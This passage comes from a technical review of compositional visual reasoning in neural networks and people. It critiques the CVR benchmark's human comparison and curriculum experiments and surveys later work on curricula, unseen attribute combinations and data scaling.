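| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 0 | 57.9% | 14 |

Raw accuracies understate the gap at 20 problems, because a quarter of all guesses are right. If a learner solves some of the problems and guesses on the rest, a score of 78.7% means it solves about 72% of them, and a score of 45.7% means it solves about 28%.

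The choice of tasks doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison. Each network's average on the 45 tasks is within two points of its average on all 103, with both 20 and 1,000 examples.

The small number of participants is a bigger problem. Twenty-one people attempted six tasks each, which makes 126 attempts, or an average of 2.8 per task. Zerroug and colleagues support their design by citing Fleuret and colleagues' experiment on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, but 20 people attempted every problem in that experiment. With three people on a task, a single person can determine whether it counts as learned. If two of them score 95% and the third never finds the rule and scores 25%, the average is 72%, below the 80% threshold. The overall figure of 78.7% is more reliable because it draws on all 126 attempts, though these came from only 21 people. The count of 26 tasks above 80% is much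 less certain, and the human result for any single task is very unreliable.

There is also no human learning curve. The only human result is a single average at 20 problems, which doesn't separate early answers from late ones. If it covers all 20 answers, quite different kinds of learning could produce it. People would score about 78.7% if they guessed on the first five or six problems of every task and then made no mistakes, or if they saw the rule immediately in 72% of the tasks and never found it in the others. They would need about six examples per rule in the first case, while in the second they would need none for the rules they could learn and more than 20 for the rest.

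A person who understands the instruction "find the odd one out" can solve the first problem without earlier examples, because every odd-one-out problem contains its own examples of the rule. In the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, by contrast, a person has to guess until some labelled images have appeared. A randomly initialised network starts without the odd-one-out instruction, so it must learn from the labels what kind of answer is wanted.

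### What "50 times" means

Zerroug and colleagues wrote in the conclusion of their June 2022 preprint that even the best pretrained networks need 50 times as many training examples as people to reach the same accuracy. They changed this to "orders of magnitude" in the published conclusion, but the caption of the human comparison still gives 50. The figure is 1,000 training examples divided by 20, and the accuracies at those two points, 78.3% and 78.7%, are close enough for the comparison.

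However, people may have needed fewer than the 20 problems the experimenters gave them. If they would have done as well with ten, the multiple would be 100. The multiple of 50 is also only for ResNet-50 with self-supervised pretraining. Without pretraining, ResNet-50 was well below human accuracy at 1,000 examples per rule and, judging by its average on all 103 rules, well above it at 10,000, so its multiple is between 50 and 500.

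Counting examples per rule also leaves out most of what the network saw. It trained on all 103 rules at once, so it reached 78.3% after seeing 103,000 problems, about 860 times as many as the 120 that a participant saw over six tasks. The per-rule ratio of 50 is fairer if the goal is for a network to learn the whole benchmark. But it doesn't show that a network could learn one new rule equally well from 1,000 examples, because the jointly trained network may have benefited from the other 102,000. When trained on each rule separately, with the same pretraining, ResNet-50 averaged 67.7% at 1,000 examples.

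The network was also pretrained on a million images. These had no labels, so they aren't examples in the usual sense, but they gave the network more exposure to CVR shapes than the 412,000 images in its 103,000 labelled problems did. Each participant saw 480 images.

People had far more visual experience outside the task than the networks did. A twenty-year-old who has moved their eyes three times a second for 16 hours a day has had roughly 1.3 billion glimpses of the world, and has spent much of that time comparing sizes, matching shapes and noticing what contains what. Zerroug and colleagues pretrained the networks to narrow this gap, but a million still images of outlines provide much less experience than two decades of sight, and it isn't obvious how to make the two equal. The experiment therefore measures how quickly an experienced adult and a much less experienced network learn a new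 rule. We can't tell from it whether people learn faster because their brains learn more efficiently or because they already know the elementary relations.

Some differences favour the network. In joint training, it received a token that identified the rule. Networks also normally train on the same examples many times, but sample efficiency counts only distinct examples.

For these reasons, "50 times" is best read as a rough description of one comparison. The result at a fixed number of examples is more reliable. With 20 problems per rule, people scored 33 points higher than the best network on the same tasks, a gap much too large to be explained by the small number of participants or the choice of architecture.

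### Later results

Since 2022, researchers have tested large multimodal models on CVR without training them on it. Cao, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?*, used 309 CVR problems and gave each model the four images and a description of the task. GPT-4o answered 42.5% correctly and GPT-4V 36.3%. The three Claude 3 models scored between 25.6% and 27.8%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on 309 problems. Prompting GPT-4o to work through the objects' attributes step by step raised its score to 44.0%.

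Cao and colleagues remark that GPT-4o almost matched ResNet-50 and ViT-small trained on 1,000 examples. That holds for the versions trained individually from random weights, which scored 44.8% and 35.1%. But ResNet-50 reached 59.2% in joint training, and every pretrained version of either network did better than GPT-4o. The comparison with people favors people, because their 78.7% comes from the original test, in which each person had 20 problems per task, while the multimodal models had no practice. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a historical baseline and only weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

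*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to giving people and models the same information. Using the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, the researchers showed five models between one and nine labelled images and asked them to classify another. They ran 2,070 trials per model on newly generated images and compared the results with existing data from people. All five models did worse than people and gained less from each example. In the fitted curves, each additional example multiplied people's odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by about 1.19, compared with 1.10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.09 for GPT-4o and 1.04 for InternVL2.5-38B, which gained the least.

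This slope separates learning from starting ability. A model that already recognises many relations can score well with one example and still learn little from the next eight. Between one example and nine, people's odds of answering correctly rose almost fourfold and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about twofold. On problems with six objects, four of the five models were at chance however many examples they saw, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was somewhat above it. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models struggled more to separate many objects in one image than with the relations themselves. If so, some of the apparent slowness in learning rules is a failure to see the scene properly. These models, too, are from 2023 and 2024.

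Researchers have moved towards smaller training sets for newer specialised networks. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests networks on a different odd-one-out task, in which one object has the wrong orientation, with as few as 100 training examples. Two transformer-based networks with up to 2.9 times as many adjustable weights as the new design did poorly with 100 examples. The test suggests that researchers now take performance with few training examples more seriously, though it has no bearing on CVR's human baseline.

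The most recent results on CVR come from Wizwand's leaderboard *Compositional Visual Reasoning on CVR 34 (test)*, which lists a method called PR-A2CL from March 2026.

| Learner | Elementary rules | Composite rules |
|---|---|---|
| PR-A2CL, 1,000 examples per task | 99.3% | 89.1% |
| People | 97.6% | 74% |
| PR-A2CL, 20 examples per task | 71.8% | 39.2% |

The human figures appear to be the 2022 test results split into two parts, because averaging 97.6% on the nine elementary rules and 74% on the 36 combinations, weighted by number of tasks, gives the overall score of 78.7%. People were almost perfect on the elementary rules and made nearly all their mistakes on the combinations. PR-A2CL scores higher than people on both parts with 1,000 examples per task, so it must need fewer than 1,000 to match them, which is less than 50 times as many as people saw.

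With 20 examples, PR-A2CL is still far behind people. If its results cover the same 45 tasks, it averages 91.1% with 1,000 examples and 45.7% with 20. The pretrained ResNet-50 of 2022 scored 78.3% and 45.7%. By that comparison, four years of work greatly improved results with 1,000 examples but not with 20. If PR-A2CL was not pretrained, though, matching the ResNet-50 with 20 examples would itself be an advance.

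People's average advantage in learning from few examples probably doesn't extend to every combination of relations. On rules that combine contact with rotation, Wizwand lists people at 30%, barely better than guessing, and PR-A2CL at 65.1% with 20 examples. On rules that combine colour with position, people score 57.5% and PR-A2CL 26.2%. With so few participants per task, the human scores for individual pairs of relations could easily be off by 20 points, but the 35-point gap on contact and rotation is hard to explain by that alone.

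## Does learning elementary relations make their combinations easier to learn?

People in the CVR experiment may have learned new rules quickly because they could already judge size, shape and contact. One way to test this explanation is to teach a network the elementary relations and then measure how many examples it needs to learn a combination of them. Zerroug and colleagues ran three experiments on this question. In joint training, one network learned all 103 rules together, so practice on one rule could help with another that shared a relation. In the curriculum condition, a network learned elementary relations first and then a rule that combined them. In the reverse curriculum, a network learned a composite rule and was then tested on the elementary relations without further training.

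A network that has learned elementary relations might need fewer examples to learn a new combination of them, or it might handle the combination with no examples at all, which is compositional generalisation. The CVR experiments provide little evidence about this second ability. In the first two experiments, the networks trained on every composite rule that appeared in their tests, and the reverse curriculum tests elementary relations the networks have already seen rather than new combinations.

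### Joint training

Zerroug and colleagues reason that a network that reuses its skills should learn more efficiently when it trains on all the rules together. They report that, across training-set sizes, ResNet-50 did better in joint training than in individual training, while ViT-small did worse. Their accuracies only partly support this report. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from individual to joint training.

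| Starting point | Network | 20 examples per rule | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ResNet-50 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −2.6 | −0.1 | +13.4 | +14.4 |
| Random | ViT-small | −1.3 | −2.3 | −2.9 | −3.8 | −3.9 | −3.7 |
| Random | SCL | −1.1 | −4.2 | −2.0 | +4.1 | +11.8 | +12.8 |
| Random | WReN | −3.2 | −4.4 | −4.4 | −4.0 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Random | SCL-ResNet-18 | −5.0 | −8.9 | −6.2 | +1.1 | +8.7 | +15.7 |
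| Self-supervised | ResNet-50 | +3.8 | +3.0 | +2.4 | +2.7 | +7.0 | +11.5 |
| Self-supervised | ViT-small | −7.4 | −12.1 | −14.0 | −13.4 | −8.7 | −4.8 |

Joint training helped the randomly initialised ResNet-50 only with 500 or more examples per rule. With 100 per rule it did not help, even though the joint network was trained on 10,300 labelled problems and each individual network on only 100. Joint training also made SCL, WReN and SCL-ResNet-18 perform worse with small training sets and better with large ones.

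A likely reason is that twenty examples of each rule are too few for a randomly initialised network to learn most elementary relations, so it has little to reuse and the other 102 rules mainly interfere with learning. The pretrained ResNet-50, which started with useful visual features, gained from joint training at every size. But joint training hurt ViT-small even more with pretraining than without it, so useful features alone don't ensure a gain.

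Joint training also provides much more than practice on shared relations. The network trains on 103 times as many images, which could improve its vision in general, and gets 103 times as much practice at finding an odd one out. Learning to see outlines probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because joint training still helped a copy of ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on a million CVR images. At 1,000 examples, the gain was 14.4 points without pretraining and 11.5 with it. The remaining gain could still come from practice at comparing four images. A better control would train one network on a target rule plus 50 rules that share its relations, and another on the same target plus 50 rules that don't.

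### Which rules gained and which lost

The results for individual rules are better evidence of reuse than the averages. The next table shows the accuracy of the randomly initialised ResNet-50 with 1,000 examples per rule. Where several rules combine the same pair of relations, it gives their average accuracy.

| Rule | Individual training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 24% | 88% |
| Rotation | 26% | 74% |
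| Flip | 27% | 73% |
| Colour | 68% | 26% |
| Count | 85% | 98% |
| Contact | 85% | 98% |
| Insideness | 99% | 100% |
| Insideness and contact | 26% | 98% |
| Count and contact | 41% | 92% |
| Shape and size | 26% | 51% |
| Shape and count | 25% | 25% |
| Shape and contact | 26% | 27% |

The combination of insideness and contact is the clearest success. ResNet-50 could learn either relation from 1,000 examples, but it performed at chance when trained on 1,000 examples of the rule that combines them. In joint training it scored 98% on that rule, so the other rules must have taught it something that the combination's own examples did not. This result would be expected if the network reused what it learned about each relation, but only one CVR rule combines that pair.

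Shape, rotation and flip improved together. All three depend on comparing outlines closely, which suggests the network learned one skill from many rules when no single rule provided enough practice. SCL-ResNet-18 improved in the same way, from 25% to 90% on shape. ViT-small stayed at chance on shape in both kinds of training, so it had no such skill to transfer. In their preprint, Zerroug and colleagues suggest that cutting an image into patches makes it hard for a transformer to detect and group outlines that have no texture.

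The last two rows show that a network can do well on two relations and still fail to learn their combination from a fairly large number of examples. The joint network scored 88% on shape and 98% on count, but was at chance on the two rules that combine them. It did no better on the four rules that combine shape with contact. It was trained on 1,000 examples of each of these composite rules.

Joint training also made some rules harder, including colour, even though Zerroug and colleagues list it among the elementary rules that all the networks can solve. This may be partly because colour is a target in at most 26 of the 103 rules, so the network usually does well to ignore it. But there must be another cause, because shape is a target in at most 28 rules and improved greatly. ResNet-50 could still use colour in joint training. It averaged 61% on the two rules that combine colour with size,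 compared with 60% in individual training. With 10,000 examples per rule, it passed 80% on all but ten rules, so it must have passed 80% on at least seven of the 17 or more that involve colour.

### Elementary relations first

For the curriculum condition, Zerroug and colleagues chose composite rules that combine at least two different elementary relations. They trained each network on those relations until its accuracy stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on the composite rule with 20 to 1,000 examples. They compared it with the same network trained on the composite rule from random weights. Most networks learned more efficiently with the curriculum, and the convolutional ones benefited most. Zerroug and colleagues conclude that the networks use skills from the elementary rules when they learn the combinations.

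That is a reasonable conclusion about skills in general, but the comparison doesn't show which skills helped. A network that has learned to judge shape and size has also learned to see CVR's outlines and to pick one image from four. Self-supervised pretraining, which involves no rules, raised ResNet-50's accuracy in individual training from 44.8% to 67.7% with 1,000 examples. Some of the curriculum's benefit probably also comes from learning that isn't specific to the rules. To measure the contribution of the relations themselves, an experimenter could teach one network shape and size and another colour and count, then fine-tune both on the shape-and-size rule. Only the first network's extra gain over the second would be evidence that it reused the relevant relations.

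The example counts in this experiment also exclude the elementary training. Suppose each elementary relation takes 1,000 examples to learn. A network prepared for the shape-and-size rule has then seen 2,000 examples before its first composite one. If it learns no other rule, this preparation reduces the total only if it saves more than 2,000 composite examples. If the network learns all 94 composite rules, the nine elementary relations require 9,000 examples altogether, or about 96 per composite rule. A curriculum is therefore more likely to reduce the total number of examples when a network will learn many combinations.

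### From combinations back to their parts

If a network solves the shape-and-size rule by judging shape and size separately, it should be able to judge each alone. In the preprint, Zerroug and colleagues tested this with the reverse curriculum. They took composite rules on which a network had passed 80% with 1,000 examples and tested that network on the elementary rules without fine-tuning. Every network did worse on the elementary rules than on the combinations. In the discussion, they write that the networks "do not necessarily" use a strategy that decomposes the task. In the conclusion, they state more firmly that convolutional networks do not learn by decomposing tasks.

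The experiment does not fully support the firmer statement, because the elementary problems differ from the composite ones in more than the number of relations. In the elementary size rule, each image contains one object, and the learner must compare sizes across images. In the shape-and-size rule, each image contains four objects, and the learner must compare copies of an outline within an image. A network could be excellent at detecting unequal sizes within an image and have no way to apply that ability to four images of one object each. Every image with a single object satisfies the rule that copies of the same outline have the same size, so a network that correctly applied what it had learned would find no odd image.

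Jointly trained networks also rely on a rule token to identify the rule. A network trained only on composite rules has never used the token for an elementary rule, so it receives an unfamiliar vector along with an unfamiliar scene. The two directions of the experiment are unequal too, because only networks in the curriculum condition could adjust to the new rule through fine-tuning. A fairer test would fine-tune the reverse-curriculum networks on a few elementary examples and measure how much less training they need than a randomly initialised network.

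Other CVR results still give some support to Zerroug and colleagues' suspicion. In individual training with 1,000 examples, ResNet-50 scored 94% on the rule that combines size with rotation but only 26% on rotation alone. SCL and WReN also scored above 80% on the combination and near chance on rotation. These networks trained directly on the elementary rotation rule, so neither a strange token nor a lack of practice explains their failure on it. They must have solved the combination without a general ability to judge rotation. They might have used a shortcut, or a narrower judgement of rotation that suits that rule's scenes.

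### Training order and unseen combinations

Experiments on people give more direct evidence about compositional generalisation. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, asked people to drag a cartoon pirate to a location indicated by a coloured shape. Five colours and five shapes made 25 cues. In the grid version, one attribute determined the horizontal position and the other the vertical. In the polar version, they determined the angle and distance from the centre. Participants received feedback on nine cues and none on the other 16, which they could place only by combining what they had learned about each colour and shape.

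The nine training cues were either aligned or diagonal. Aligned cues showed one colour in all five shapes and one shape in all five colours, so that only one attribute changed at a time. Diagonal cues changed both attributes together. In a second experiment, all the cues were aligned, but some participants saw them in blocks that varied first one attribute and then the other, while others saw them shuffled. The table shows how many participants placed the 16 untrained cues better than a random model in the second half of the experiment.

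| Version and training | People | Standard networks | Gating networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, aligned | 75% | 0% | 83% |
| Grid, diagonal | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| Polar, aligned | 84% | 0% | 90% |
| Polar, diagonal | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| Grid, blocked | 81% | 2% | 81% |
| Grid, shuffled | 60% | 0% | 75% |
| Polar, blocked | 92% | 21% | 84% |
| Polar, shuffled | 80% | 23% | 72% |

People did better when one attribute changed at a time, and better still when those changes came in blocks. The effects were stronger in the grid version than in the polar version. The percentages cover only the 478 of 605 participants who learned the training cues well enough. The standard networks learned the training cues but mostly failed on the rest, and blocking didn't help them.

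Dekker and colleagues then built the gating network, which adds a gate to every connection between an input (a colour or shape) and an output (a direction of movement). The predicted position is ẑ = W g(U) x, where x is the cue, W holds the ordinary weights and g(U) opens or closes each connection. All the gates start closed, and one opens when its input and output repeatedly change together across trials. If the shape stays the same while the colour and the horizontal position change, the network learns to connect colour with horizontal position but not with vertical position. This bias made the networks generalise about as often as people did in most conditions, though not after diagonal training in the polar version. The difference between blocked and shuffled training was statistically significant when Dekker and colleagues compared the networks' scores, but not when they counted successful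 networks.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* explains the same human results differently. In-context learning means working out a rule from recent examples without changing any weights, while in-weight learning means slowly adjusting the weights. On this account, in-context learning produces both the compositional generalisation and the advantage of blocking, and in-weight learning produces the advantage of mixed training on tasks where composition is difficult or impossible. Either mechanism could explain why people benefit from a training order that does not help a standard network. At least on this task, neither explains much about vision, because Dekker and colleagues gave their networks the colour and shape directly rather than as an image.

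The order in which people learn operations can change which rule they learn, as well as how fast they learn it. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, people inferred how an object's stripes and spots changed a quantity. The evidence fitted two rules. One multiplies the quantity by the number of stripes and then subtracts the number of spots, while the other subtracts first. With a starting quantity of 3, two stripes and one spot, the first rule gives 5 and the second gives 4. People tended to treat whichever operation they had learned first as a unit and build the second around it. This reuse can lead to a different rule from the one the experimenter had in mind.

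### When learning the parts first does harm

Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, gave 200 people and a large set of simulated networks a task that could not be solved from color or direction alone. Participants watched moving dots and pressed one key for "yellow and up" or "blue and down", and another for "yellow and down" or "blue and up". There were four training orders. Difficulty rose steadily in the first, varied at random in the second and stayed high in the third. The fourth began mostly with half of the combinations, such as the two yellow ones, and ended mostly with the other half. The table shows the proportion of learners who scored above 65% on a final test of difficult trials.

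| Training order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 60% | 11.5% |
| Random difficulty | 40% | 1.1% |
| Hard throughout | 30% | 0% |
| Half the combinations first | 16% | 0% |

The human test had only 16 trials, so passing required at least 11 correct answers. Someone pressing keys at random would pass about 10% of the time, so hardly anyone in the last group had learned the whole rule. Yet that group had the second-highest accuracy at the end of training. Almost all the networks trained in this order also scored above 65% by then, but none did in the test.

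Showing one attribute at a time helped people in Dekker and colleagues' grid task but hurt them in the dot task. The most likely explanation is that a colour in the grid task always means the same position, whatever shape it comes with, while "up" in the dot task requires one key for yellow dots and the other for blue. Someone who starts with yellow dots learns that "up" means the first key, and then has to unlearn it. Practice on a part helps if the part has the same meaning in the combination. CVR's elementary rules meet this condition only loosely, because judging size across four images is not quite the same as judging size between two copies of an outline.

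When Strittmatter and colleagues continued to train the networks on hard trials, those that had started with random or consistently high difficulty eventually caught up with the easy-to-hard group, so compared with those two schedules, the easy-to-hard curriculum had only made learning faster. The networks that had started with half the combinations were still at chance after a thousand times as much training as they had received at first. The experiment has limited implications for networks such as ResNet-50 because its networks had just four hidden units, and "easy" meant that the dots were less noisy, not that the rule had fewer parts. Strittmatter and colleagues note that earlier work found that this kind of curriculum helped small networks but not deep ones.

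### Curricula in larger visual systems

In one experiment on images, a curriculum improved accuracy on a compositional test. *Spatial relation learning in complementary scenarios with deep neural networks* describes a network that first learned spatial relations between two objects, where left and right depend on the direction one object faces. It then learned relations in scenes of three objects, where two of the objects together determine the direction. The network reached about 90% accuracy on a compositional validation set, compared with 74.5% for the same network without the first stage. The first stage also gave the network extra training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 15-point gain came from the order of learning.

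*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) controls for the number of examples, though its tasks are arithmetic rather than visual. One transformer received *m* examples of each of two subtasks and then *n* examples of the task that combines them. The comparison network received 2*m* + *n* examples of the combined task. With *m* = 11 and *n* = 2, both received 24 examples, but only two of the first network's were of the combined task. The first network was still more robust on combined tasks that had not appeared in training. Here subtask examples helped more than additional examples of the combined task, which is stronger evidence for reuse than CVR's curriculum provides.

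A curriculum can reduce the total number of training episodes, even when its earlier stages are counted. In *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025), agents learned the meanings of determiners and prepositions by acting on instructions in a simulated world. Agents that learned four simple determiners before all eight needed 15% fewer episodes in total than agents that started with all eight. Adding an earlier stage with just two determiners did not reduce the total further. With prepositions, which produce many more combinations, the extra stage reduced the total from 2.87 million episodes to 2.18 million. The experimenters chose the "simple" determiners based on which ones agents learned fastest, so someone designing a curriculum for a new domain would first have to train agents to find out which concepts are easy. The simple concepts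 were also not parts of the harder ones, so the results support starting with easy concepts but don't show that learning the parts of a concept makes the whole easier to learn.

Researchers have recently applied staged training to large vision-language models. *CURV* (2026) teaches a model to read the basic elements of charts before it answers questions about them. Training the same base model without the stages improved accuracy less, and the gap widened as the questions became more complex. This fits the idea that complex questions reuse the elementary skills, although harder questions also leave more room for improvement. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learns to use visual tools before it is trained to answer correctly. When the researchers rewarded correct answers from the start, the model came to favor reasoning in text over using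 the tools. Without the first stage, training did little to encourage the skill that the model was meant to reuse.

Sorting training examples by difficulty often helps little, and less than teaching a particular skill first. For language models trained on deductive reasoning, an easy-to-hard order has worked about as well as a random one. A model that sees simple problems early doesn't necessarily learn the components that later problems have in common with them.

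## Can vision models recognise unseen combinations of familiar attributes?

The CVR experiments mostly tested networks on rules they had already trained on. A test of compositional generalisation has to withhold some combinations from training, and the simplest tests do this with the attributes of a single object. For example, a network trains on red cubes and blue spheres and must then name the colour and shape of a blue cube. Naming attributes isn't a relational task, but relational tasks depend on it, because a network that misreads the colour of a blue cube can't compare that colour with another object's.

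In this version of the test, everything red in the training images is a cube and everything blue is a sphere, so a network can get every training shape right by looking only at colour. It would then call the blue cube a sphere, and that answer would fit everything it saw in training. Adding red spheres to the training images helps, because colour then no longer determines shape. A good test therefore shows each value of one attribute with several values of the other during training.

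### CLEVR's swapped colours

Johnson and colleagues built an early test of this kind, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), from CLEVR's rendered scenes. In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres have any of the eight colours in both conditions, which gives a network some evidence that colour and shape can vary separately. Networks train on 70,000 images from Condition A and then answer questions about new images from both conditions.

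The best network of 2016 named the colours of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in Condition A but only 51% of the time in Condition B. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed, so it could still recognise the colours. Its association between shape and colour was strong but not absolute, since it would have scored 0% in Condition B if it had given each shape only the four colours it had in training. On questions about material, which training had not tied to shape or colour, the same network's accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other networks showed no drop.

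Later networks did better. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports 97.35% in Condition A and 83.50% in Condition B. These figures cover all question types, including many that don't ask about colour, so they can't be compared directly with the fall from 85% to 51%.

### How similar may a test item be?

A network trained on Condition A has never seen a small red metal cube, but it has seen a small red metal sphere, which differs only in shape. A stricter test would leave no such near match in the training data. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) measure strictness with a compositional similarity index, *c*. For each test item, they count the attributes it shares with the most similar training item, and *c* is the lowest count the test allows. The count can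 be at most one less than the number of attributes, since an item that shared all of them would not be a new combination.

To make a split, an experimenter reserves some values of each attribute. A program then removes from the training data every item with reserved values on at least *c* + 1 attributes, and the removed items become the test set. Suppose objects are small or large, spheres or cubes, and red or blue, which gives eight possible objects, and the reserved values are large, cube and blue.

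| *c* | Objects removed from training | Objects left for training | Attributes the large blue cube shares with its nearest training item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The large blue cube | The other seven | 2 |
| 1 | The four with at least two reserved values | Small red sphere, large red sphere, small red cube, small blue sphere | 1 |
| 0 | The seven with at least one reserved value | Small red sphere | 0 |

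At *c* = 2, the network has seen large red cubes, so it can succeed even if it combines size and shape into a single feature for "large cube". At *c* = 1, training contains no large cubes of any colour, so the network must recognise size and shape separately. At *c* = 0, it must recognise values it has never seen, which is extrapolation rather than composition. At *c* = 3, the program removes nothing, so the test is in-distribution.

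In this small example, a lower *c* also means fewer training combinations, which would itself make the test harder. Camposampiero and colleagues kept the amount and variety of training data fixed by using datasets with more values per attribute and adjusting the reserved ranges. Their method needs one training run per network for each value of *c*, whereas testing every pair of six attributes separately would take 15 runs.

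They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets. Almost every model was perfect in-distribution, and none generalised at *c* = 0. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with *c*. On dSprites (flat shapes) and Shapes3D (rendered objects in a coloured room), most models scored about 100% when *c* was 2 or more but struggled at *c* = 1, as expected of models that fuse attributes. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference.

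The failures at *c* = 0 are weak evidence about vision, because a classifier trained without the label "large" has not learned to output it. Systems that work with continuous values can extrapolate slightly. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The generators could usually draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels, but failed at 27 and above.

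The scores at *c* = 1 can understate accuracy on individual attributes, because an answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right. A model that was 90% accurate on each of six attributes, with independent errors, would score about 53%.

### Attribute Invariant Networks

The most successful models in that comparison had a separate subnetwork for each attribute. They beat ConvNeXt, the best standard design, by an average of 21.38 percentage points, but every new attribute required another large set of weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which separate only the beginning and end of the computation. For shape, the output is

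f_shape(x) = g_shape(m(h_shape(x)))

Here x is the image, h_shape is an encoder used only for shape, m is a large middle section shared by all attributes, and g_shape is a small output layer for shape. Colour has its own h and g but uses the same m. When the network gets a colour wrong, training adjusts the colour encoder and the shared middle section but not the shape encoder. In the experiments, each encoder was only the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations for four of the six datasets.

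| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| MPI3D (photographed objects) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| Additional weights | – | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

Attribute Invariant Networks outperformed ResNet-18 by an average of 23.43 percentage points across all six datasets. Without I-RAVEN, the average gain was about 17 points. If the original network had 10 million weights, the new design would need at most 11.6 million, while separate subnetworks could need 70 million. The saving in computation is much smaller, because the shared middle section has to process each encoder's output separately.

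Why the design works is less clear. Camposampiero and colleagues prove that errors on one attribute do not alter another attribute's encoder. This follows from how the parts connect, but the shape encoder can still use colour. If most of the cubes in training are blue, an encoder trained only on shape labels can reduce its error by treating blue as a sign of a cube. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither their design nor separate subnetworks guarantee independence between attributes. Both designs also need a label for every attribute, whereas CVR labels only which image is the odd one out.

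### More images or more combinations?

A designer who can't change the network might try adding training data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, distinguish adding images of the same combinations from adding new combinations. They take two attributes with *n* values each, which gives *n*² combinations, and train on *k* combinations for each value. With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, the training set contains 8 of the 16 combinations. Increasing *k* or *n* adds new ones. Other properties, such as position, vary freely within each combination.

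With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, ResNet-50 was almost perfect on new images of the combinations it had seen, but its accuracy fell sharply on the three it hadn't. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 points to roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. This is probably because each colour had appeared with only two of the digits, so a network that uses colour as a cue will rule out the third, which is always the right answer in an unseen combination. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 points, so some attributes are harder for networks to separate than others.

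Quadrupling the number of images barely helped in the main experiment on dataset size. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones, even though some datasets had up to 120,000 images. But this experiment used *k* = 1, so each colour appeared with only one digit, and the network could not have learned from more images of the same pairs which attribute a label referred to. A repetition on MPI3D is better evidence because it used *k* = 2, and extra images did not help there either.

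Raising *k* or *n* did improve accuracy. The next table gives the average accuracy for the two attributes on unseen combinations, after training on 60,000 images. FSprites is a set of irregular shapes that Uselis and colleagues created.

| Dataset | Combinations seen per value | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
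| FSprites | 13 of 14 | 80.1% | 66.0% |

Training ResNet-50 on twice as many combinations of digit and colour raised its accuracy by 29 points, with no increase in the number of images. On FSprites, the transformer's accuracy fell to 57.3% when the number of images doubled to 120,000. Uselis and colleagues write that ResNet-50 consistently generalised better than the transformer, but the transformer was ahead in one of these three comparisons. All the accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the unseen combinations.

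More values also helped when *k* stayed the same, even though the network saw a smaller fraction of the grid. With *k* = 2, it sees half of a 4 × 4 grid but a fifth of a 10 × 10 grid. More values may help because memorising each combination gets harder as the number of combinations grows, which makes separate features for the two attributes more worthwhile.

Sethi and colleagues found much the same thing in networks that draw images instead of recognising them. When the training set was fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, generators drew unseen pairs of colour and shape more accurately if the set covered more pairs. More images per pair gave no consistent gain. In experiments with about 15,000 images each, accuracy on unseen pairs was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more.

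Training on a larger share of the combinations did not help with every pair of attributes. Generators that combined shape with count drew the right shape only 10% of the time on unseen combinations, even after training on 75% of all combinations. In most of their drawings, objects touched, and the scoring program treated touching objects as one.

### What changes inside the network

A network's last layers turn each image into a list of numbers, or vector, from which simple classifiers read the answer. This internal code is linearly factored if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each part:

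u(red cube) = u(red) + u(cube)

Changing a cube to a sphere then shifts the vector in the same way whatever the cube's colour. Uselis and colleagues measure how closely a network approaches this ideal with

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − û(x)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

where f(x) is the network's vector for an image, û(x) is the sum of the vectors for its attributes, and f̄ is the average vector over all images. An R² of 1 means that the sums reproduce the code exactly. They also measure the angles between the vectors for different attributes. If the colour vectors are at right angles to the shape vectors, a change of colour will not look like a change of shape.

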